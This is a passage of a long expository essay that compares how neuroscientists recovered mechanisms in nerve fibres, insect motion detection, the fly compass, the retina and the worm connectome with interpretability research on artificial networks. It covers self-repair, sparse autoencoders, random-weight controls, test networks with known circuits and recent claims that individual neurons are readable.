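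When the researchers briefly silenced one side with a laser, its activity soon returned to where it would have been otherwise. Existing models predicted that it would resume where it had stopped and then run late, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016). The team considered whether the silenced side was copying another area, or whether each side held the plan and corrected the other. The table shows whether a silenced side's activity should recover under each of four possible accounts.

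| Account | One side silenced | Both sides silenced | Sides disconnected, one silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side holds the plan in isolation | No | No | No |
| Neither side can hold the plan without the other | No | No | No |
| Both sides copy the plan from a third area | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each side holds the plan and can restore the other | Yes | No | No |
| **Result** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

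Only the fourth account fits. Silencing both sides could not alone have excluded a third area, because the sudden loss of input from both sides might have disrupted that area too, as silencing Nif disrupted HVC. The experiment with disconnected sides answers this objection, because one side was undisturbed and could have kept a third area working, but the silenced side still didn't recover.

The account doesn't hold equally for every mouse. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both sides of the brain in 39 mice while silencing one side. In many mice, each side kept the plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left side erased the plan on the right, but silencing the right didn't erase the plan on the left. These mice had used their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left side of the brain,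 to feel the object that told them where to lick. When the researchers trained other mice with the object on the left, the asymmetry reversed. Silencing one side reduced correct choices only from 83.9% to 77.3% on average, but mice whose undisturbed side could hold the plan alone recovered much better than the rest. Averaging over all the mice would have hidden these differences between them.

The two accounts of self-repair predict different results only when an intervention weakens the signal without removing it. In the invented example, weakening the head's signal from 4 to 2 makes the opposing neuron subtract 1 instead of 2, so the score falls from 2 to 1. A backup that activates only when the signal disappears would stay inactive. In general, an opposing neuron should respond in proportion to the change, while a backup should stay at its resting level until the signal drops below some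 threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers set these neurons to different doses, λ, and measured how much each later part contributed to the verdict. They fitted a straight line:

contribution = *own* + *γ*λ

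The constant *own* is the part's contribution at a dose of zero, and the slope *γ* measures how strongly the part follows the main neurons. A negative *γ* means that the part opposes them. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 later parts, and negative in 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range.

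This favours the explanation that some parts oppose others all along, rather than switching on as a backup when another part is removed, at least for these parts and this task. Ahmad and colleagues had picked parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of opposing parts can't be used to estimate the proportion in the models as a whole. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a straight line. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two studies removed different parts and measured different outputs. Ahmad and colleagues also examined GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary, in which earlier researchers had identified "backup" heads. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the signal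 they had seemed to replace.

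## When has neuroscience recovered a mechanism, and what did it take?

Li and colleagues' mouse experiments ruled out three of four accounts of motor planning, but the surviving account includes little detail about how individual neurons connect. In a few cases, neuroscientists have proposed a much more detailed mechanism, and later researchers with better instruments have checked its parts.

### Gates in a nerve fibre

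A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the voltage across a cell's membrane that travels along the cell's fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley explained it in 1952 from experiments on the squid's giant axon, a fibre up to about a millimetre thick. The voltage controls how easily ions cross the membrane, and the movement of ions changes the voltage, so it was hard to study either effect alone. They solved this with a voltage clamp, an electronic circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to keep it there. They also separated the sodium current from the potassium current by replacing sodium in the surrounding fluid.

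After a sudden step in voltage, the potassium current started slowly, sped up and then levelled off. Hodgkin and Huxley could reproduce this curve by supposing that potassium crosses at a given site only when four charged particles in the membrane have all moved into place. Later researchers called such particles gates. If each gate is open with probability *n*, the membrane's conductance for potassium is

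*g*ₖ = *ḡ*ₖ*n*⁴

where *ḡ*ₖ is the conductance with every gate open. When *n* is 0.1, only one site in 10,000 lets potassium through, and when *n* is 0.9, about two-thirds do. The sodium current rises quickly but then shuts off even if the voltage stays high, so its equation has three gates that open (*m*) and one that closes (*h*):

*g*ₙₐ = *ḡ*ₙₐ*m*³*h*

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to currents measured while the voltage was clamped, which prevents an impulse. When they used the equations to calculate how the voltage would change without the clamp, the result was an impulse of the right shape. Its calculated speed was 18.8 metres a second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

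Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for the physical picture behind them, including the gates. Better evidence came from other measurements. If charged gates move, they should produce a tiny current of their own, and Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla detected it in 1973. Later work showed that ions cross through separate channels, which open and close abruptly, and that the potassium channel has four similar subunits, each with a voltage sensor. The match between the four subunits and *n*⁴ was partly luck, since Hodgkin and Huxley had noticed that a fifth or sixth power might fit slightly better and kept four for simplicity. The sodium equation was less accurate. It treats the closing gate as independent of the three opening gates, but in the real channel closing depends largely on the opening gates having moved.

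### A motion detector inferred from a beetle

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt worked only from behaviour. In experiments published in 1956, they held a beetle by its back inside a striped drum and gave it a lightweight straw globe to grip. The beetle turned the globe as it walked, and the paths on the globe kept forking, so the experimenters could count how often it chose left or right.

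They then replaced the moving stripes with single changes of brightness at neighbouring points. If one point brightened and then the next one did, the beetle turned in the direction of the sequence. It did the same if both darkened. But if the first brightened and the second darkened, it turned the other way. Two pluses or two minuses gave one result and a mixed pair gave the opposite, which is the rule for multiplying signs. Hassenstein and Reichardt therefore proposed that the beetle multiplies the signal from one point, after a delay *τ*, by the current signal from its neighbour, and subtracts the mirror-image product:

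*R* = *A*(*t* − *τ*)*B*(*t*) − *A*(*t*)*B*(*t* − *τ*)

This detector responds to how many stripes pass per second rather than to their speed, so doubling the width of the stripes should double the speed that produces the strongest response. Later experiments on insects found this effect.

It took more than half a century to find T4 and T5, the cells that first detect motion in a fly. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, by Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), summarises what experimenters had established. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type has a subtype for each of the four main directions. Their input cells don't prefer any direction. The fly therefore compares signals from neighbouring points with different delays, as the beetle's turning suggested.

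The fly's circuit differs in detail from Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector, which handles brightening and darkening in one multiplication. The fly sends them down largely separate pathways and does the subtraction mostly in later cells. A cell can also prefer a direction in more than one way. It might respond only when a delayed signal from one point coincides with a new signal from the next, or it might respond to one point unless delayed inhibition from its neighbour cancels the response. The table gives the responses of an idealised cell of each kind.

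| Stimulus | Delayed multiplication | Delayed inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Flash at the point that excites the cell | 0 | 1 |
| Motion in the preferred direction | 1 | 1 |
| Motion in the opposite direction | 0 | 0 |

Both cells respond differently to the two directions, so an animal could use either to turn correctly. Only recording from the cell and comparing its responses to motion and to single flashes can show whether preferred motion enhances the response or opposite motion suppresses it. Lappalainen and colleagues report that voltage recordings from T4 show suppression without enhancement. That seemed to count against multiplication, but in 2022 Lukas Groschner, Alexander Borst and colleagues found that one of T4's inhibitory inputs falls silent just as an excitatory input arrives, and that the combination amplifies the response much as multiplication would. The beetle experiments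 gave the right algorithm at a coarse level, but they could not have shown which cells or synapses carry it out.

### A ring that theorists drew first

Some neurons in a rat's brain fire only when the rat faces a particular direction, and they keep firing in darkness. In the 1990s theorists proposed an explanation called a ring attractor. The model treats the neurons as a circle ordered by preferred direction, in which each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away. Activity gathers into a single bump, which marks the rat's heading and stays in place without input. Two more rings of neurons, one active during left turns and the other during right turns, move the bump around the circle.

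The circle was a way of drawing the connections, and the theory didn't require the neurons to be physically arranged in a circle. But in 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found neurons in the fruit fly whose activity tracked the fly's heading, and these neurons fill a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. A bump of activity moved around the doughnut as the fly turned.

A bump that follows the heading might be a copy of one that another circuit generates. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested this by using light to create a second bump elsewhere. As the new bump grew, the old one faded and disappeared. After the light went off, the new bump settled at a normal size and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The neurons continued to represent a false heading without the light,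 so they must help to maintain the bump.

The gradual drift also counted against a simpler circuit in which the most active neurons merely silence the rest, because the bump in such a circuit should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. Kim and colleagues then compared two ring models. In one, excitation reaches only near neighbours. In the other, every neuron influences every other by an amount that varies smoothly with distance, and the bump needs stronger stimulation to jump further. The light needed for a 180° jump did not differ significantly from that needed for a 90° jump, which favoured the first model. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman calls this the "clearest, cleanest example" of a neural ring attractor.

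Other predictions held up. Turner-Evans et al. (2017) and another group identified neurons that shift the bump when the fly turns, much as a 1995 theory had proposed. An electron-microscope study, *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* (2020), found connections suited to holding the bump, shifting it and tying it to landmarks. It also found connections that no theory had predicted, between branches that both send and receive signals.

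A ring can work with fewer neurons than theorists had assumed. They expected the bump in a small ring to slide towards a few favoured headings. The fly's ring is very small, yet Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) saw no sign of favoured headings when they imaged flies walking in darkness (*Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*). They proved that a small ring can work perfectly if the local excitation has exactly the right strength. In their model, a ring of *N* neurons has *N* − 3 such strengths. A ring of six, for example, works at strengths of 2.4, 4 and 12, but at 3 or 6 the bump gets stuck.

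It is unclear how a real fly keeps its ring so well tuned. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), Yad and Nabila trained model networks on the compass wiring of four flies. The networks held a heading to within 1.6°, but raising or lowering every weight by 1% increased the error to between 10° and 28°. The real compass drifts gradually in darkness instead of failing like this. *From Synapses to Dynamics* (2025) adjusted only the properties of whole cell types and obtained a model that its abstract describes as robust. The fragility may therefore come from how Yad and Nabila trained their networks rather than from the wiring.

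The same algorithm can also run on different wiring. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) modelled the heading circuits of the fly and the locust. Both could work as ring attractors, but the fly circuit responded faster to turns and the locust circuit tolerated more noise.

### Hidden cells in models of the retina

Researchers have found plausible internal parts of the retina by fitting a network to its output. Niru Maheswaranathan, Stephen Baccus and colleagues reported in 2023 that a three-layer network, fitted to the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural scenes, predicted those responses almost as well as the noise allowed. They then compared the network's internal units with separate recordings, not used in the fitting, of interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. For each interneuron they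 searched for the unit with the most similar activity, and the best matches were close.

The network also reproduced effects it had not been fitted to. For instance, when a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire at about the time the next flash was due. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, a later study of the mouse retina, notes that analysing the parts of such a network offered explanations of this and other complicated responses in terms of simpler steps.

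This is stronger evidence than a good regression score, because each interneuron had to resemble a single unit. But picking the best match from many units makes some resemblance likely, and two cells with similar activity can have different connections.

*Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, by Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), examines what a researcher must already know to recover a circuit's connections. The team simulated retina-like circuits and trained a second network to recover each one from its inputs and outputs. This worked well when anatomical constraints left about 500 possible connections and the team specified which were excitatory and which were inhibitory, but it failed when they didn't specify this.

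A simple identity shows one reason why signs matter:

max(0, *x*) = *x* + max(0, −*x*)

The left side describes a cell that responds when *x* is positive, while the right side describes a cell that responds when *x* is negative, plus a direct connection that bypasses the cell. Both circuits give the same output for every input, but knowing that the cell's input is excitatory rules out the second.

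Bagherian and colleagues then used recordings from 14 mouse ganglion cells of one type. Earlier experiments had given strong evidence that cells that respond to darkening excite these ganglion cells, and that cells that respond to brightening inhibit them through an intermediate cell. The fitted networks included both pathways every time. They also included an extra excitatory pathway, which the researchers offered as a hypothesis for biologists to test.

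### What a wiring diagram adds

The worm *C. elegans* seems an ideal case for explaining a nervous system from its wiring, because it has only 302 neurons and most of its wiring diagram has been available since 1986. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in the heads of 113 worms one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs, or 66% of those possible in the head, the closest anyone had come to measuring every neuron's influence on every other. About 6% of the pairs passed a strict test for a reliable response.

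Directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other, but many connected pairs showed no influence. Randi and colleagues also built a simulation from the wiring diagram, using gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. It predicted the sizes of the responses worse than guessing the average. Adjusting the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements helped, but agreement was still poor.

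One reason is that worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells the neurons don't touch. Stimulating a neuron called RID strongly activated three types of neuron that, according to the wiring, should hardly have responded. In mutant worms that can't release most of these chemicals, the responses shrank or disappeared, and the mutants' signals matched the wiring diagram somewhat better overall.

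The simulation's assumptions about timing may explain part of the mismatch, and the worms were immobilised and came from an unusually sluggish strain. Still, the measured influences predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. Later work has often targeted only part of the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, simulates a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling, and compares their simulated responses with a map of measured influences.

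In the fly's visual system, a wiring diagram has been much more useful. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of 45,669 model neurons with the connections of 64 real cell types. The diagram doesn't show how quickly a neuron responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse. But the fly's eye repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, so the team assumed that cells of one type are alike, which reduced more than a million unknowns to 734. They set these values by training the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies.

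They trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with 26 published studies. Together, the networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers brightening or darkening. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 detect motion, that the cells providing their input don't, and that T4 uses fast excitation with delayed inhibition from one side. For a cell type called Tm4, however, the predicted response to a flash of light was the opposite of the real cell's.

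Both the detailed wiring and training on the task improved the predictions. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted cells' preferences for brightening or darkening, but not for direction of motion. Networks trained on the task but given only which cell types connect predicted activity poorly.

Constraining the networks with both the wiring and the task still left more than one solution. In some networks, the T4 subtype that should prefer upward motion preferred downward motion. Their average error on the task was 5.316, compared with 5.297 for the networks with the correct preference. In the incorrect networks, the preferences of two inhibitory cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, were also swapped. Recording the T4 cell's preferred direction in a real fly was enough to rule out these networks, which also corrected the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9.

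The worm simulation faced a harder test than the fly networks. It had to predict how strongly thousands of pairs of neurons interact, while the fly networks mostly had to predict what each cell type responds to most strongly. The fly modellers also knew what the circuit was for, and they predicted results that others had already published. Predicting unknown results is harder. Seung (2024) attempts this in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, arguing from the connections alone that six little-studied cell types help the fly see the orientation of shapes.

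By 2026 researchers had begun to check how much such models depend on choices the wiring doesn't determine. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) re-examined the common argument that a circuit's wiring must matter if a model with the real connections outperforms one with scrambled connections. Modellers often tune the unmeasured properties until the real wiring works, then give the scrambled version the same values. When Liu did this with Lappalainen and colleagues' networks, a mirror image of the fly's wiring scored worse than a spatially scrambled version in all 50, even though the mirror image can do the task almost as well as the original.

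In a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours, the real output wiring was 0.09 more accurate than a shuffled version, even when Liu tuned each separately. When Liu allowed only parameter values consistent with data from real flies, the real wiring was 0.09 less accurate. At the most realistic setting, the model with the real wiring didn't learn at all. Flies do learn, so the model must be wrong. The heading circuit passed every version of the test, because no bump of activity persisted without the real arrangement of connections.

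The diagrams also contain errors. Yad and Nabila compared the synapses that two different programs detected in images of the same fly. On their main measure, the two versions of the compass circuit differed about 80% as much as the circuits of the two most similar flies did. Networks trained on one version failed on the other.

### Were these the easy cases?

In each success, the researchers asked about a narrow function, such as holding one angle or telling left from right, so they knew which facts about the cells they could ignore. They also closely controlled the input, such as a voltage, a pair of flashes or a spot of light on the ring. For the nerve impulse, the motion detector and the compass, someone had written down a hypothesis precise enough for an experiment to contradict. The microprocessor study had a perfect wiring diagram but no such hypothesis.

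Some successes came without all of these advantages. Hassenstein and Reichardt recovered an algorithm without a wiring diagram or any way to intervene inside the beetle, but they did not identify the parts that carry it out. That took recordings, silencing neurons and electron microscopy in the fly.

These cases may be famous only because they worked, and they may have worked because the systems were easy. Hodgkin and Huxley used the squid because its axon is huge. The fly's eye is very regular, and signals in the retina flow mostly one way. Nobody has counted how many precise hypotheses about narrow functions failed, so the success rate of this approach is unknown. A plausible model of the mushroom body failed even though the mushroom body has a fairly narrow function and a complete wiring diagram.

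The objection is right about how far the successes generalise, but it is weaker against the studies that removed one advantage at a time from the same system. Lappalainen and colleagues' networks got worse without the detailed wiring or the training task, and Bagherian and colleagues' method failed without the signs. Adding the wiring diagram greatly improved the circuit recovered from the simulated zebrafish. The choice of an easy system can't explain these differences, because the system stayed the same.

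The compass is also a partial exception to the idea that only the edges of the nervous system are tractable. It lies deep in the brain, its neurons feed back on one another, and it represents something the fly can't directly see. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, a 2026 paper, notes that larval zebrafish seem to have a similar ring. But the fly's ring was visible in its anatomy. In the mammals that inspired the theory, heading cells' activity appears to move along a ring, but according to Noorman and colleagues, nobody had yet been able to measure how those cells connect.

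## What does full access to an artificial network change?

Researchers can already measure the connections in an artificial network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in its 2023 article *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that they can also record every unit at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

| What researchers have | The difficulty with brains that it removes |
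|---|---|
| Every weight | A connectome mostly lacks the strength and sign of connections |
| Every activation, without noise | An unrecorded neuron may drive both the recorded activity and the behaviour |
| Exact repetition | The same stimulus produces a different response each time |
| Any input, in any quantity | Sessions are short, and the animal learns during them |
| Any intervention, fully reversible | Lesions are permanent, and drugs and currents can disturb neighbouring cells |
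| Gradients | Experimenters have to test parts one at a time |
| Identical copies | No two brains are alike, and each permanent lesion needs another animal |
| Retraining | Nobody can raise the same animal twice with one thing changed |
| Saved copies from training | Nobody can go back to a brain as it was before it learned something |

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each unit, showing how much the output would change if that unit's activation changed very slightly. Training depends on gradients, so the software can calculate all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. Multiplying a unit's slope by its activation gives an estimate of how much removing the unit would lower the output. The invented unit that computes max(0, 2*a* + *b*) outputs 3 when *a* = 2 and *b* = −1. The slope for *a* is 2, so the estimated drop from removing *a* is 2 × 2 = 4. The true drop is 3,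 because the output can't go below zero. Such estimates are rough, but researchers can use them to choose which of a million units to test properly.

Intervening on a unit in an artificial network takes so little compute that researchers can try it on every unit. Each layer of a transformer contains attention and a block of ordinary units called an MLP, and interpretability researchers call these units neurons. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about the language model Qwen3-8B, reports an experiment that pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. The replies did not always repeat exactly, because computers process prompts in batches and tiny rounding differences between batches can grow. Under strong pushes, about a third of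 the replies changed when only the batch changed, although 536 of 580 clear personas came back in reruns with three batch layouts.

Researchers can copy a network before training it further, then compare the two versions to see exactly what the training changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Neuroscientists can compare an animal before and after it learns, but they can't do so for every cell.

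### What the microprocessor study left unused

Jonas and Kording also had complete data on the microprocessor they studied, but their analyses still didn't find an adder. Lack of access can't explain this failure, so it is unclear why full access should help with neural networks.

The objection is sound for the first two rows of the table but weaker for the others. Jonas and Kording recorded only three games, never stimulated small groups of transistors, and didn't use the results of one analysis to design the next experiment. Other advantages didn't exist for the chip. A transistor in the simulation was either on or off, so it had no useful slope. Nobody had trained the chip, so there was nothing to retrain and no learning history to examine.

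Some problems would remain even if a researcher used everything in the table. The weights already describe a network completely and exactly, but no one can follow billions of numbers, so researchers need a shorter description that keeps what matters. To write one, they have to decide what to treat as a part of the network. They also need a way to tell whether the description is right.

Deciding on the parts may be the hardest of these. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes setting out to explain how training selects circuits, assuming that the boundaries between circuits were a detail someone could work out later. The essay concludes that those boundaries are the main source of confusion.

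### Sparse autoencoders

By 2023, many researchers had stopped treating individual neurons as the basic parts of a network, even though they seem the natural choice, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The Anthropic article describes one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

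The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns. For example, three concepts can share two units if their patterns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. Each unit is then active for more than one concept. To read out a concept, a later unit multiplies the activity by that concept's pattern, adds up the results and treats a negative total as zero. If only the first concept is present, its readout is 1 and the others are zero. If the first two are present together, their readouts both drop to 0.5, so the scheme works well only when few concepts are present at a time.

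If networks do this, the concepts are real parts but the neurons are not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is meant to recover the concepts. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a model of brain recordings, gives the equations for a common version. The steps are:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of data and save the activations **x** of one layer. Each **x** is a list of *d* numbers.
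2. Subtract a constant list **b** and multiply by a table of weights to get *n* scores, where *n* is larger than *d*. Each score belongs to one "feature".
3. Keep the *k* largest scores and set the others to zero: **z** = TopK(*W*ₑₙ꜀(**x** − **b**)).
4. Rebuild the activations from the remaining scores: **x̂** = *W*_dec**z** + **b**. Each feature contributes a fixed pattern, multiplied by its score.
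5. Adjust all the autoencoder's weights to reduce the squared error, ‖**x** − **x̂**‖², and repeat.

Afterwards a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which each feature is active and gives it a name.

These steps don't take into account what the rest of the network does with **x**, so they don't determine a unique set of features. Suppose a layer has four units that stand for red, blue, square and circle, so that a red square gives (1, 0, 1, 0). A dictionary with those four features can rebuild every activation exactly, using two features at a time. A dictionary with the features "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle" can also do this, using one at a time. If a later layer uses only the colour, the first dictionary describes the mechanism better. But the squared error is zero for both, so it can't distinguish them, and a researcher who sets *k* to 1 gets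 the second.

Real dictionaries have thousands or millions of features, so there are many more ways to divide things up. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights produce partly different dictionaries.

The rebuilt activations are also imperfect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing one layer's activations with the best autoencoders' versions. The language model usually became as poor at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the self-repair study, replied that it is hard to convert prediction error into computing power accurately. But Bushnaq's worry doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a dictionary could miss half of a model's features,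 or even 90%, and the model's average prediction error might rise only slightly.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

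*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, using random weights so that the model had learned nothing. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns of internal activity correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, by the usual threshold that about one test in twenty passes by luck. A probe also did better than chance at classifying sentences it hadn't been trained on.

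Correcting for the number of tests removes chance correlations, but a probe can succeed on a random network for reasons other than chance. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different activity, and the probe learns to tell them apart.

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on transformers with random weights and scored the features with a standard automatic procedure. A language model describes each feature from examples, and the score reflects how well the description predicts when the feature is active. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers. A feature that is active for a single word is easy to describe in either kind of network, so an easy description is not evidence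 that the network learned anything. The features of trained networks may still be meaningful, but showing this requires a different test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the same failure for maps of which pixels influenced a decision, for circuit searches, and for methods that match a network's internal activity to an algorithm by intervening on it. It recommends running every analysis on a suitable control as well. Randomising all the network's weights shows whether the finding requires any learning. Randomising a single block of layers shows whether it depends on that block, and a partly trained copy shows whether it appeared early or late in training. For probes, such a comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Twenty random controls are enough for a conventional significance test, because by chance alone the real network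 would beat all twenty only one time in 21.

Full access makes these controls possible, and many take no more computing than running the model once. No neuroscientist can scramble every synapse in a mouse and record from it again. But a control can only show that an explanation lacks support. If an explanation passes, many others could pass the same control.

### Networks that contain a known algorithm

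Researchers can check an explanation against the truth by building a network whose mechanism they already know. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might report what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, and the transformer carries it out step by step. Researchers can then test whether a method recovers those steps. But Tracr's networks are much tidier than trained ones, because Tracr stores each variable in the program separately.

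InterpBench, a set of test networks from 2024, gets closer to ordinary training. The method starts with an algorithm and assigns each of its variables to a part of a transformer. Training copies that part's activation from one input to another and adjusts the weights until the output changes as the algorithm's would. It also copies the activations of parts that should play no role, and adjusts the weights until this has no effect. The finished network has ordinary-looking weights and a known circuit.

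If a method fails on these networks, there is good reason to doubt it. Success is harder to interpret because the networks are small and each variable is located in one place, as circuit searches assume. Lindsay's warning about test systems with tidy answers applies here.

Real networks may represent features in ways that systematically mislead the methods used to study them. In *Representation biases* (2025), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks often represent simple features much more strongly than complex ones, even when they compute both equally well. A simple feature might be whether a certain word is present, and a complex one might be whether exactly one of two words is present.

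Suppose a network's hidden layer has two units, one with activation 3*s* and the other with activation *c*, where *s* is a simple feature and *c* a complex one. The features are independent and each has a variance of 1. The next layer divides the first activation by 3, so both features affect the output equally. But *s* accounts for 9/10 of the variance in the hidden activity, so a researcher looking for the largest patterns in that activity will find *s* and might dismiss *c* as noise.

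Comparisons between networks can also mislead. Suppose two other networks each have half of this one's mechanism. Under CKA, the similarity measure that Han and colleagues tested, the one that computes only *s* scores 0.99 against this network, and the one that computes only *c* scores 0.11.

Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computer's activity looks random to anyone without the key, yet every step of the calculation is correct. Nobody suggests that language models learn to do this, but the example shows that a system can use information that no ordinary decoder would find. A complete recording therefore does not guarantee that the important variables will stand out.

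### The claim that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata makes the most optimistic recent argument in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for confusing neurons, and that researchers can study neurons directly without first training an autoencoder. Cammarata helped start the study of single neurons while at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, so both he and his employer have a stake in the answer.

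Much of the evidence comes from retraining. Almost no neuron made sense in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network that early researchers studied most. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. On the superposition account, a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts, so the smallest versions should have been the most confusing. Instead, a small network had one neuron for cars in general where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Nobody could carry out this test on an animal. Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

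The figure that attracted the most attention concerns a language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata judged the two signs, or "poles", separately. In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the model, the tools and the standard had all changed.

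"One main job" is a generous category, as Cammarata admits, and it includes neurons that also have minor related jobs. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines counts as having one job. The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored, and on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Cammarata attaches little importance to the exact number and says he kept it because early readers wanted one.

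It is also easier to make up a plausible story for why something fits a looser category. Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining oddities come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Saved copies of the network from training can show whether the neuron passed through "diy". Without them, a critic could reasonably say that a clever person can connect any two phrases this way. Cammarata reports seeing this kind of growth everywhere he has looked.

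### How Goodfire tested the claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them.

The team first asked how many neurons matter at any moment. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, which raised the model's average error in predicting text by only 2.9%. A neuron therefore affects the model's predictions mainly when it activates strongly.

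Tigges and colleagues next defined a neuron's jobs by its connections rather than by whether the texts that activate it resemble one another. They traced which earlier parts of the network drive the neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

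AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions in several tests:

- **Prediction.** It judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The team removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones estimated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
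- **Writing.** It wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most convincing. The test of prediction against random text is fairly easy to pass, because a vague description like "American places" would separate Colorado passages from most other writing. Heap and colleagues' result also suggests that neurons in a random network might pass that test. But a random network can't predict text to begin with, so removing one of its neurons does no damage that a good description could repair.

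In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion using another definition, based on what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it fire. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. The neuron therefore has a single function when judged by its output, although its inputs suggest two. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

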